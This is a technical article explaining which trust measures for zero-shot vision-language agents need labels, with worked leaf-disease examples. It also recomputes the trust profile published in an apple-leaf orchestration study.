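# Judging whether to trust an AI agent from its zero-shot answers on unlabelled images: what calibration, reliability and consistency measures can and cannot show

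## What a trust profile is and which of its measures need labels

A trust profile is a set of summary measures that people use to decide how far to rely on one AI agent. The measures are computed in advance from a log of the agent's answers. An agent here is an AI system that receives an image and a prompt and returns a class, usually with a confidence figure and a short reason. Most such agents are vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that take images and text and reply in text. Users often run them zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task or worked examples of it. Zero-shot use is quick and cheap, but it doesn't give the user the test results that building a classifier normally produces.

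Suppose an assessor at a fruit growers' cooperative wants 4,000 photographs of apple leaves sorted into black-rot, healthy, rust and scab. An AI agent can do this overnight and produce a log with a class, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a reason for each photograph. A plant pathologist might check a few dozen leaves in an afternoon, so nobody is going to check all 4,000. The assessor can still compute many numbers from the log, and some of them look like evidence that the agent is right. But most of the measures that bear on whether it is right also require the correct class for each leaf, which the log does not contain.

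### Hidden labels and absent labels

A label is the correct class of an image according to a source other than the agent, such as a pathologist or a laboratory test. An image can be called "unlabelled" because its label is hidden, meaning that the assessor has it but leaves it out of the prompt, or because its label is absent, meaning that nobody has it. The agent receives the same image and prompt in both cases, so its log looks the same. The assessor can compute every measure when the labels are hidden, but none that depends on correctness when they are absent.

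Published work can fail to distinguish measures that need labels from those that don't. *Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust* (Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) profiles two agents on apple-leaf images "presented without ground-truth labels during evaluation", yet its profiles include calibration errors, which can't be computed without those labels.

### Ten images, worked through

An invented log of an agent's answers on ten leaf images shows how each measure works, though it is far too small to judge a real agent. The agent answered for every image under two wordings of the prompt, and a second agent answered under the first wording. The confidence recorded is the first agent's confidence in its answer under the first wording.

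| Image | Answer | Confidence | Answer, second wording | Second agent's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scab | 0.95 | scab | scab | scab |
| 2 | scab | 0.95 | scab | rust | scab |
| 3 | rust | 0.95 | rust | rust | rust |
| 4 | scab | 0.95 | scab | scab | black-rot |
| 5 | scab | 0.95 | rust | black-rot | rust |
| 6 | healthy | 0.85 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 7 | healthy | 0.85 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
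| 8 | scab | 0.85 | scab | scab | black-rot |
| 9 | rust | 0.75 | scab | rust | rust |
| 10 | scab | 0.75 | scab | healthy | healthy |

Four measures can still be computed without the last column. They include mean confidence, which is 0.88, and the spread of predicted classes, which is six scab, two rust, two healthy and no black-rot.

The consistency gap is the share of images whose answer changes between two wordings of the prompt. With $\hat{y}_i^{(1)}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(2)}$ for the two answers to image $i$, and $n$ images,

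$$\text{consistency gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(1)} \neq \hat{y}_i^{(2)}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The new wording changes the answers on images 5 and 9, so the gap is 0.2. The answer on image 5 goes from wrong to right and the answer on image 9 from right to wrong, but the formula counts both changes the same way.

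Other studies measure consistency slightly differently. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, uses the flip rate, the share of samples on which at least one paraphrase of the question changes the answer. With one paraphrase, this is the same as the consistency gap. Adding paraphrases can raise the flip rate but not lower it, so two flip rates are comparable only if they use the same number of paraphrases. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses text questions, repeats each question eleven times and measures the share of the most frequent answer. With four options, this score cannot fall below 3/11, or about 0.27, because at least three of the eleven answers must be the same.

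Agreement compares different agents instead of one agent with itself. The two agents give the same class on seven of the ten images, so agreement is 0.7. On images 4 and 8, both agents answer scab, but the label is black-rot.

Uncover the labels and the rest follows. Accuracy, the share of answers that match the label, is 6 out of 10.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

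$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, and the radiology study *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) uses them. The answers for the ten leaves fall into three of these bins. Five answers have a confidence of 0.95 and three of them are right, so the distance between confidence and accuracy is 0.35. Three have a confidence of 0.85 and two are right, a distance of about 0.183. Two have a confidence of 0.75 and one is right, a distance of 0.25. Weighted by each bin's share of the answers (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), these distances add up to an ECE of 0.28.

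That is also mean confidence minus accuracy, 0.88 less 0.60. The two match because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so no gaps cancel when averaged. If some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, ECE would be larger than the overall difference. Small bins also add noise, because the accuracy of a two-image bin can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The overconfidence ratio is the share of high-confidence answers that are wrong. With $c_i$ for the confidence, $y_i$ for the label and the threshold that Roumeliotis and colleagues use,

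$$\text{overconfidence ratio} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{y}_i \neq y_i,\ c_i > 0.9\}|}{|\{i : c_i > 0.9\}|}.$$

Five answers have confidence above 0.9 and two of them are wrong, so the error rate among high-confidence answers is 0.4. A careless reader may mistake this for the share of wrong answers that had high confidence, which is 2 out of 4.

None of this shows whether confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A crude measure of discrimination is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong. Here the gap is 0.883 − 0.875 = 0.008, which is close to zero.

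The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes it as the probability that a correct sample gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. To compute it, pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with half a point for a tie:

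$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n_{\text{right}} \times n_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right–wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the same confidence in 9 and the lower confidence in 7. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 12.5/24, or 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that counts only strict wins. As printed, it yields 8/24, or 0.33, for the same log, as if the agent were more confident when wrong. Agents that return round numbers produce many ties, so anyone comparing two published AUROCs needs to know how each study handled them.

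AUROC depends only on how an agent's confidence scores are ordered, while the confidence gap measures how much higher they are for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that returned 0.91 for every right answer and 0.90 for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but a confidence gap of only 0.01.

The radiology study uses AUROC differently, to measure how well the probability that the model gives to a finding ranks images that show the finding above images that do not. In a trust profile, AUROC measures how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

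The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one figure. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - r_i)^2.$$

The ten answers in the log score 0.32, where lower is better. The agent would have scored 0.24 if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.6, so its varying confidences were worse than a well-chosen constant.

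### Which measures survive without labels

| Measure | Computed from | Needs labels? | Value in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | confidences | no | 0.88 |
| Spread of predicted classes | answers | no | 6 scab, 2 rust, 2 healthy |
| Consistency gap | one agent's answers to two wordings | no | 0.20 |
| Agreement | two agents' answers | no | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | answers, labels | yes | 0.60 |
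| Expected calibration error | answers, confidences, labels | yes | 0.28 |
| Overconfidence ratio | answers, confidences, labels | yes | 0.40 |
| Confidence gap | answers, confidences, labels | yes | 0.008 |
| AUROC | answers, confidences, labels | yes | 0.52 |
| Brier score | answers, confidences, labels | yes | 0.32 |

Every measure of calibration or discrimination falls in the lower part. A measure belongs there if computing it requires knowing whether answers were right, and its name may not make this clear. Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, sounds similar to the consistency gap, but it needs labels. They run each task several times, use labels to find the share $\hat{p}$ of runs that succeed, and compute $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. The score can also be high when the answers are inconsistent. An agent that called a black-rot leaf rust, then scab, then healthy would fail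 all three times and score 1, the maximum.

An assessor without labels for the folder could fill in the lower rows by measuring ECE on another labelled set, but would have to assume that it holds for the folder. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object to a similar assumption. They examined a proposal to estimate a classifier's error from the disagreement between separately trained copies, which works if the copies together are well calibrated. They point out that checking this calibration requires labels for the data being evaluated, unless one assumes that calibration carries over from another dataset. In their experiments it did not carry over, and calibration got worse as the copies disagreed more, which is when the estimate would matter most. Their evidence concerns trained networks, not prompted agents, but the circularity of needing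 labels to justify a method meant to avoid them does not depend on the type of model.

### Two extreme agents

Suppose an agent attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.5. The assessor would know that about 1,600 of the 4,000 leaves have the wrong class, but not which ones. Sending the least confident fifth to the pathologist would mean picking 800 leaves at random. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of language models, reports AUROC beside ECE because a confidence estimate can be calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures.

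Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested a model very close to this agent. The small open model Qwen2-VL-2B answered multiple-choice questions about 100 food photographs, both clean and degraded by effects such as blur, glare and darkness. The numerical confidence the model stated in its replies had an ECE of only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56. The model's token probability, which is the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, had a worse ECE of 0.053 but an AUROC of 0.95 on the same predictions. Choosing between the two signals by ECE would therefore favour stated confidence, which barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

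If a model always states about the same confidence, it is well calibrated only on images where its accuracy is close to that confidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) found that the same model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, while its accuracy fell from 0.99 on clean photographs to 0.22 on the darkest. ECE on the darkest photographs was 0.650, which is the stated 0.87 less the accuracy. (*Bigger or Cheaper?* gives this model an accuracy of 0.60 at the same darkness, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but both figures are well below 0.87.) On one set of tilted photographs, the stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.50. Where the model made almost no errors, there were too few pairs to compute an AUROC, and Ferdous warns against treating those blanks as evidence of good calibration.

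The other extreme agent answers "scab" for every picture. Its consistency gap is 0 under any rewording, and it agrees perfectly with a copy of itself. It would be right on two of the ten leaves. In an orchard where nine leaves in ten have scab, it would be right nine times in ten, although its skill would be the same. The spread of predicted classes is the only label-free measure that could make an assessor suspicious, and only if they doubt that every leaf in the folder has scab.

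*Consistent but Dangerous* gives a medical example. A model that answers "yes" to every question about pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) has a flip rate of 0% and can look accurate where effusions are common. Across five model configurations and two X-ray datasets, the models with the lowest flip rates kept the largest share of their answers when the researchers removed the image.

Training a model only for consistency can make it give the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this result from training a model to give matching answers to paraphrased questions, in the hope that it would settle on the correct ones. Giving one answer to everything satisfies that objective completely, so the objective also needed a term for accuracy, which requires labels.

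### Two uses of "reliability"

In measurement theory, an agent that always answers "scab" is reliable, because its answers are consistent. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), on the machine marking of pupils' answers, defines reliability as the consistency of scores under relevant variation, such as running the model again. It treats whether the scores support their intended use as a separate matter, validity. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) applies the same terms to images. It tested models on eye charts in which every symbol pointed the same way, and counted how often a model gave all the symbols on a chart one direction, a reliability measure "computable without the answer key". Google's Gemini, in its Fast mode, did so on 96% of charts but was 43% accurate.

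Engineers mostly use "reliability" to mean correct performance, and by that standard the scab agent is very unreliable. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, adopts a standard definition of reliability, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", and calls reliability a goal for "overall correctness". NIST's initial draft of March 2022, in a copy with comments by the consultancy Avanade, instead defines reliability as whether a model "consistently generates the same results".

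Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" even more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, and they treat it as independent of raw accuracy. But their predictability score is one minus the Brier score, so measuring reliability their way still requires labels.

A supplier who calls an agent "96% reliable" may therefore mean that it repeats its answers or that its answers are right, and only the second claim requires someone to have examined the leaves to check those answers. From here on, "consistency" means repeatability and "accuracy" means correctness. Any sentence that uses "reliability" specifies which sense applies.

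## A published profile checked line by line: the apple-leaf disease study

The apple-leaf study by Roumeliotis and colleagues contains a complete trust profile of two agents, with twelve figures for each. A reader can recompute most of the figures from the others. Most are accuracy in another form, and two do not match the definitions in the paper's methods.

### Design of the study

The researchers wanted to know whether general-purpose agents could diagnose leaf disease without training if the system tracked how far each agent could be trusted. They used 800 photographs of apple leaves in four classes (black rot, healthy, rust and scab), with 512 for training, 128 for validation and 160 for testing. The two agents were GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a small version of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Each agent received one photograph at a time and returned a class,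 a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. Qwen's replies often didn't follow the required format, so the researchers prompted it again, up to a fixed number of times.

A third model, OpenAI's o3-mini, acted as the orchestrator, which weighed the two agents' replies and issued the final answer. The researchers chose it because it cannot process images, so that its own reading of a leaf would not bias its judgement of the agents.

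The researchers ran three experiments and scored each on the same 160 test images. In Experiment I, the agents worked zero-shot, and o3-mini made its decision from the classes, reasons and confidences they gave. In Experiment II, the researchers first fine-tuned both agents, or trained them further, on labelled leaves. In Experiment III, the agents worked zero-shot again, but o3-mini also received their trust profiles and the results of an image search, and it could ask the agents to reconsider.

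The same group published some useful baselines earlier that year in *Plant Disease Detection through Multimodal Large Language Models and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025). They tested GPT-4o on leaves from PlantVillage, a public collection of labelled photographs, taking 200 apple leaves per class and splitting them into sets of the same three sizes. Both papers report that fine-tuning GPT-4o took 1,778 seconds and cost $47.53, so they almost certainly used the same images.

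### Where the labels came in

The profiles in Experiment III come from the agents' zero-shot answers on the 512 training images. The labels were hidden from the agents, but the researchers used them to score the answers. The paper correctly describes a "hidden-labeled training set" in one place, but elsewhere it says the system reaches near-fine-tuned accuracy "without labeled training data".

Ten of the twelve figures in the profile need labels. The other two are mean confidence and the number of answers that count as high-confidence. Mean confidence is higher for Qwen (0.945) than for GPT-4o (0.877), although Qwen is less accurate. The number of high-confidence answers is 512 for both. Without labels, a reader could not have told from the profile that GPT-4o was the more accurate agent.

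*SpatiO* (2026), which coordinates vision-language agents to answer questions about spatial relations, is more explicit about its use of labels. It sets its initial trust scores with 150 labelled samples, 30 for each category of question. It calls this phase supervised and distinguishes it from the later phase, when the system answers new questions.

### Recomputing the figures

The table below gives the published profile, apart from the significance values for the correlations, and shows how each figure follows from others.

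| Figure | Qwen-2.5-VL | GPT-4o | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.492 | 0.584 | 252 and 299 right out of 512 |
| Mean confidence | 0.945 | 0.877 | needs no labels |
| High-confidence answers | 512 | 512 | every answer |
| High-confidence wrong answers | 260 | 213 | every wrong answer |
| Overconfidence ratio | 0.508 | 0.416 | 1 − accuracy |
| Expected calibration error | 0.453 | 0.293 | mean confidence − accuracy |
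| Mean confidence when right | 0.950 | 0.890 | |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.941 | 0.860 | |
| Confidence gap | 0.009 | 0.030 | difference between the two rows above |
| Confidence–correctness correlation | 0.126 | 0.361 | confidence gap, rescaled |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.495 | 0.592 | accuracy × confidence when right ÷ mean confidence |

All 512 answers from each agent count as high-confidence, so each agent's overconfidence ratio is the same as its error rate. Roumeliotis and colleagues cite GPT-4o's lower ratio, and its 213 high-confidence errors compared with Qwen's 260, as signs of "greater reliability under uncertainty". Both comparisons show only that GPT-4o made fewer errors.

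The threshold of 0.9 stated in the methods cannot have produced GPT-4o's figures, because the mean of its 512 confidences is 0.877, and it would be above 0.9 if all of them were. The researchers must have used a lower threshold for this agent. On the 160 test images in Experiment I, at least three quarters of GPT-4o's confidences were 0.90 or lower, and the lowest was 0.70. Qwen's mean of 0.945 is compatible with a threshold of 0.9, but its lowest confidence on the test images was 0.80, so the researchers probably used a lower threshold for Qwen too.

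This error may have made GPT-4o look worse than it was. Its confidence tended to be higher when it was right, so its error rate on answers above 0.9 was probably below 0.416. The researchers have released their code and data, so it should be possible to recompute the ratio at the stated threshold.

Mean confidence minus accuracy is 0.945 − 0.492 = 0.453 for Qwen and 0.877 − 0.584 = 0.293 for GPT-4o, exactly the published values of expected calibration error (ECE). As in the ten-leaf example, the two quantities match because the agents were overconfident in every bin. That is the only information ECE adds here, since accuracy and mean confidence alone could not rule out some underconfident bins.

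The same subtraction explains why GPT-4o's ECE is 0.160 lower than Qwen's. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.092 of the difference and lower stated confidence for the other 0.068. Subtracting 0.068 from each of Qwen's stated confidences would have lowered its ECE by that amount without changing any of its answers.

Confidence-weighted accuracy gives more weight to answers an agent is more confident in. It rises well above ordinary accuracy only when the agent is much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Neither agent was, so the weighting raised the score by 0.003 for Qwen and 0.008 for GPT-4o.

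That leaves the confidence gap and the correlation, which do measure something else. They show whether confidence was higher on right answers, which neither accuracy nor mean confidence can show. The two are closely related. If $a$ is accuracy and $s$ is the standard deviation of the agent's confidences, the correlation between confidence and correctness is

$$r = \text{confidence gap} \times \frac{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{s}.$$

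With the published gaps and correlations, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.041 for GPT-4o and 0.036 for Qwen. The researchers report 0.042 for both agents on the test images, so these columns appear sound.

GPT-4o kept nearly all its confidences within a narrow range, so its gap of 0.030 is about 0.7 standard deviations, enough for its confidence to carry some information about which answers were right. Qwen's gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Its correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.0042), but with 512 answers even a weak correlation can be. Based on the squared correlations, confidence is associated with 13% of the variation in correctness for GPT-4o and under 2% for Qwen. Roumeliotis and colleagues also describe Qwen's confidence as poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers.

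### One abbreviation for two measures

The paper uses "CG" for the consistency gap in its methods and for the confidence gap in its results. The note beneath the table of trust metrics defines most of the abbreviations but not CG.

The table's values for Qwen (0.009) and GPT-4o (0.030) are each model's mean confidence when right minus its mean confidence when wrong. They cannot be consistency gaps, because no whole number of changed answers on 512 images rounds to either value. Four changes would give 0.008 and five would give 0.010, while fifteen would give 0.029 and sixteen would give 0.031.

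Qwen's confidence gap of 0.009 means that its confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong, which is bad. A reader who relied on the methods section would mistake this figure for a consistency gap and conclude that Qwen's answer almost never depended on the wording, which would be good.

The paper reports no consistency gap for either agent, although this is the only one of the three profile measures defined in its methods that an assessor could compute without labels. The figure would have been useful because the researchers list among their limitations that prompt wording strongly affects the agents' answers.

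### What raised accuracy from 48% to 86%

The study's main claim is that trust-aware orchestration raised accuracy from 48.13% in Experiment I to 85.63% in Experiment III. The 77.94% improvement reported in the abstract is relative to the starting accuracy. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 37.5 percentage points, from 77 of the 160 test leaves to 137. The gain is far larger than chance could produce on 160 images, but it is hard to attribute to the trust profiles because the researchers added an image search and a second round of answers at the same time.

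The image search uses a database of photographs that all have class labels. It finds the photographs most similar to each test leaf using CLIP, a model that converts similar images into similar lists of numbers. Each photograph it finds counts as a vote for its own class, weighted in proportion to its similarity to the test leaf. The confidence for a class is its share of the total vote. In the paper's example, the confidences are 0.5005 for scab, 0.3996 for healthy and 0.0999 for rust, which is about what ten photographs would give if five were labelled scab, four healthy and one rust.

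This is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and it could sort the leaves without any agent or orchestrator. Roumeliotis and colleagues describe the search as a way to improve "without manual annotation or gradient updates". The search does avoid retraining the agents, but someone had to annotate the photographs in the database.

The trust profiles were meant to help o3-mini decide when to accept an agent's answer and when to request another. In practice, o3-mini sent all 160 images back for re-evaluation, which the researchers attribute to the agents' low trust scores. A rule that sent back every image would have done the same, so the profiles did not help o3-mini choose which images to re-evaluate. They could still have affected how it weighed the revised answers.

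In one of the paper's examples of re-evaluation, Qwen first answered scab and GPT-4o answered rust, each with a confidence of 0.85. The search returned rust with a confidence of 1.0. After o3-mini prompted both agents to reconsider using this result, Qwen switched to rust at 0.95 and GPT-4o raised its confidence to 1.0. In its explanation, o3-mini wrote that the agents had "independently classified" the leaf as rust, and it gave that answer a confidence of 0.975. But neither revised answer was independent, because both agents had received the search result.

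Other counts in the paper suggest that both agents probably gained most of their accuracy by copying the search's recommendation, since they were nearly always right when they followed it and usually wrong when they didn't. GPT-4o kept its first answer against the recommendation on 20 images and was right on only 3 of them. (The search must have recommended a different class for these 20. GPT-4o cannot have changed its answer on the other 140, since the researchers report that it gave up a correct answer only three times.) Its final accuracy was 87.50%, or 140 of the 160 images, so it was right on 137 of the other 140. Qwen kept its first answer against the recommendation on 47 images and was right on 5. Its final accuracy was 73.13%, or 117 images, so it was right on 112 of the other 113.

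Another count for Qwen is inconsistent with these. The researchers report that it changed a right answer to a wrong one 22 times. Adding the 42 images on which it held out and was wrong gives 64 errors, but an accuracy of 73.13% means it made only 43. GPT-4o's 17 errors from holding out and 3 from switching add up to 20, which matches its accuracy.

An ablation, which removes one component at a time to see how much each contributes, would have settled the question. The paper's ablation section instead compares the three complete experiments. The researchers don't report the accuracy of the image search alone or of the full system without the trust profiles. If the full system scored about 86% without the profiles, the profiles contributed nothing to the gain.

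Experiment I is also an easy baseline to beat for a system with access to labelled images. In the earlier paper by Roumeliotis and colleagues, a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 96.88% on the 160 test leaves after training on the 512 labelled ones, which took less than five minutes and cost about seven cents. The ResNet-50 got 18 more leaves right than the trust-aware system, so a user with that many labels and a fixed set of classes would have done better to train a classifier. The case for the agents is stronger where classes or crops change often. Roumeliotis and colleagues make this case, arguing that fine-tuning every agent becomes too expensive as systems grow to hundreds of them.

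### The orchestrator and its better agent

In all three experiments, the orchestrator scored below GPT-4o alone.

| | Experiment I: zero-shot | Experiment II: fine-tuned | Experiment III: profiles, search and re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accuracy | 56.88% | 98.13% | 87.50% |
| Orchestrator accuracy | 48.13% | 97.50% | 85.63% |
| GPT-4o mean confidence | 0.874 | 0.926 | 0.890 |
| Orchestrator mean confidence | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.916 |

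The differences are 14 images in Experiment I, one in Experiment II and three in Experiment III. The last two could easily be due to chance. Still, a user who had discarded the orchestrator and kept GPT-4o's answers would have done no worse in any experiment and saved the cost of two models.

The orchestrator's accuracy rose from 48% of the leaves to 86% with the full system, but its mean confidence stayed almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.916. Roumeliotis and colleagues say that the full system suppresses overconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy did shrink, from 0.44 to 0.06, but only because accuracy rose. An assessor who had only the orchestrator's confidence scores would have seen almost no difference between the two systems.

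The researchers also count how often the orchestrator disagreed with each agent in Experiment III. It disagreed with Qwen on 22 images and was right on 21 of them, which they reasonably present as a success. It disagreed with GPT-4o on 36 images and was right on 16, which they describe as surpassing GPT-4o "nearly half the time". They do not report how often GPT-4o was right on those 36, but it must have been 19, with both wrong on the remaining one, because the accuracies correspond to 140 right answers for GPT-4o and 137 for the orchestrator.

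The same arithmetic shows that the orchestrator agreed with Qwen more often than with GPT-4o. Its final answer matched Qwen's on 138 images and GPT-4o's on 124. In 22 of its 23 errors, it gave the same answer as Qwen. On at least 18 images, it repeated Qwen's wrong answer when GPT-4o was right. Roumeliotis and colleagues write that the profiles enabled the orchestrator to weight GPT-4o's predictions more heavily. If it did, the extra weight was too small to stop it from repeating many errors by Qwen, the weaker agent.

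Testing the orchestrator itself might have caught this. *Team of Thoughts* (2026), which also uses one model to combine the answers of others, scores each candidate orchestrator on questions with known answers and picks the best for each type of task. It finds that a model's size and general benchmark rank often do not predict how well it combines answers. Roumeliotis and colleagues report no such comparison, though they acknowledge that other orchestrators might perform better.

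Their profile correctly ranked GPT-4o above Qwen, which did worse on the test images. In Experiment I the orchestrator had only the agents' replies, and Qwen stated higher confidence on average (0.943 against 0.874). An orchestrator that favours the more confident agent will therefore favour the worse one, which probably explains much of the 14-image loss to GPT-4o. The profile's ranking corrects that mistake, and the profile establishes that Qwen's confidence deserves little weight, which anyone building such a system would want to know. Accuracy on the 512 labelled images would have given the same ranking, but it would not have shown how differently the two agents' confidences behave.

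Roumeliotis and colleagues also note that their system does not solve cases where both agents "confidently agree on a wrong label". The disagreement counts imply that the orchestrator accepted the same wrong class from both agents on two or three of the 160 test images. A profile cannot identify such images because its figures describe each agent's overall performance, not its answer on a particular leaf. The orchestrator cannot see the images, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong class that both agents give with high confidence.

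## What has to be assumed before answers say anything about accuracy

Any log of answers is compatible with an accuracy of 100%, if the true labels match every answer, and with 0%, if they all differ. With ten images of leaves and four classes, there are 1,048,576 possible sets of labels. One of them makes all the agent's answers right, and 59,049 make them all wrong. The log is the same whichever set is correct, so no calculation on the log alone can narrow the range of possible accuracies. Treating all the sets as equally likely doesn't help, because every agent then has an expected accuracy of 25%, whatever it answered.

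Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, works out what logic can exclude. In one example, a classifier sorts ten items into two classes, answering "a" four times and "b" six times. Before anyone sees the answers, there are 286 possible combinations of right "a" answers, right "b" answers and true "a" items. Knowing these counts reduces the possibilities to 35, which still include every score from zero to ten right.

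A second agent narrows the range of possible scores only if it disagrees with the first. The two agents in the ten-leaf log disagree on three leaves, and at most one of them can be right on each. Together they have at most 17 right answers out of 20, so at least one agent has made two or more errors. If they had agreed on every leaf, any score from 0% to 100% would still be possible.

Facts from outside the log can narrow the range of possible accuracy. Suppose a pathologist knows that only two of the ten leaves have scab, but not which two. The agent answered scab six times, so at least four of its answers are wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most 60% and could be as low as zero.

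### Renaming the classes

In the invented log below, two agents give the same confidence as each other for each leaf. Agent A names every leaf correctly under the first wording of the prompt. Agent B separates the leaves into the same groups but swaps the names "rust" and "scab".

| Leaf | Label | Confidence | A, first wording | A, second wording | B, first wording | B, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
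| 1 | rust | 0.95 | rust | rust | scab | scab |
| 2 | rust | 0.90 | rust | scab | scab | rust |
| 3 | scab | 0.95 | scab | scab | rust | rust |
| 4 | scab | 0.85 | scab | scab | rust | rust |
| 5 | healthy | 0.95 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 6 | black-rot | 0.80 | black-rot | black-rot | black-rot | black-rot |

Both agents have a mean confidence of 0.90, a consistency gap of 1/6 and the same spread of classes, but under the first wording A's accuracy is 100% and B's is 33%. The consistency gap cannot distinguish them because it depends only on whether answers match each other. If $\pi$ is any renaming of the classes, $\pi(\hat{y}^{(1)}) \neq \pi(\hat{y}^{(2)})$ exactly when $\hat{y}^{(1)} \neq \hat{y}^{(2)}$.

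The class counts match exactly only because A answers "rust" and "scab" equally often. Otherwise the two counts would be swapped, and an assessor who expected mostly scab might notice. An assessor who read the agent's reasons might also notice if it described bright orange spots and called them scab. In both cases, the assessor would be using knowledge of apple disease that is not in the log.

A complete swap is an extreme case, but zero-shot models mix up similar classes. Roumeliotis and colleagues found frequent confusion between black rot and rust. In *DOFA-CLIP* (2025), a model for satellite and aerial images often confused "mine" with "quarry" and "annual crop" with "permanent crop".

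Adding agents doesn't expose a mix-up they all share. Economists face the same problem when they design payments for people whose reports nobody can check. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, studied a large class of payment schemes designed without advance knowledge of how people's observations are distributed. They proved that under these schemes, telling the truth can never pay more, on average, than certain arrangements in which everyone swaps the names and then reports consistently.

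### What labels from elsewhere can add

An assessor can try to get around this with labelled images from another source. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, examined how much such images can help. In their notation, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are probabilities in the labelled source and in the target, the new images. They assume that the exact joint distribution of images and labels in the source, $p_s(x,y)$, and the exact distribution of new images, $p_t(x)$, are both known, which is far more than any assessor knows. The only unknown is $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a new image.

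Their Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the new images is identifiable (only one value is compatible with the known quantities) if and only if those quantities fix a unique $p_t(y \mid x)$.

One direction of the proof is simple, because if only one rule $p_t(y \mid x)$ fits, anyone can compute a classifier's error from it. For the other direction, suppose two different rules fit. On the images where they differ, a classifier could answer class 0 where the first rule makes class 1 more probable than the second does, and class 1 where the first makes it less probable. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first rule than under the second, and the data give no reason to prefer either rule.

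No method of estimating accuracy works for every classifier under every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Garg and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their own method, average thresholded confidence.

A method that guarantees its results without making any assumptions must be nearly useless. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves this for prediction sets, which are lists of candidate classes meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. If a method guarantees that its lists contain the right class 90% of the time, for every possible relation between images and labels, then in the worst case the lists must include on average at least 90% of all the classes, or 3.6 of the four apple-leaf classes.

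### Covariate shift and label shift

Two assumptions are common because each is strong enough to fix $p_t(y \mid x)$. Covariate shift means that the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. For instance, the new folder might contain more photographs taken in shade, while a leaf of a given appearance is as likely to have scab as before. The error rate of a classifier $f$ on the new images is then

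$$\text{error}_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right].$$

This is the error rate on the source images, with extra weight on the kinds of image that are more common in the new folder than in the source. The source must include every kind of image in the new folder, because weighting can't account for errors on kinds that are missing from the source.

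Label shift means that the mix of classes changes but the appearance of each class does not. A wet spring might produce more scab, while scabbed leaves look the same as in any other year. The weights now depend on the label:

$$\text{error}_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_s}\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right].$$

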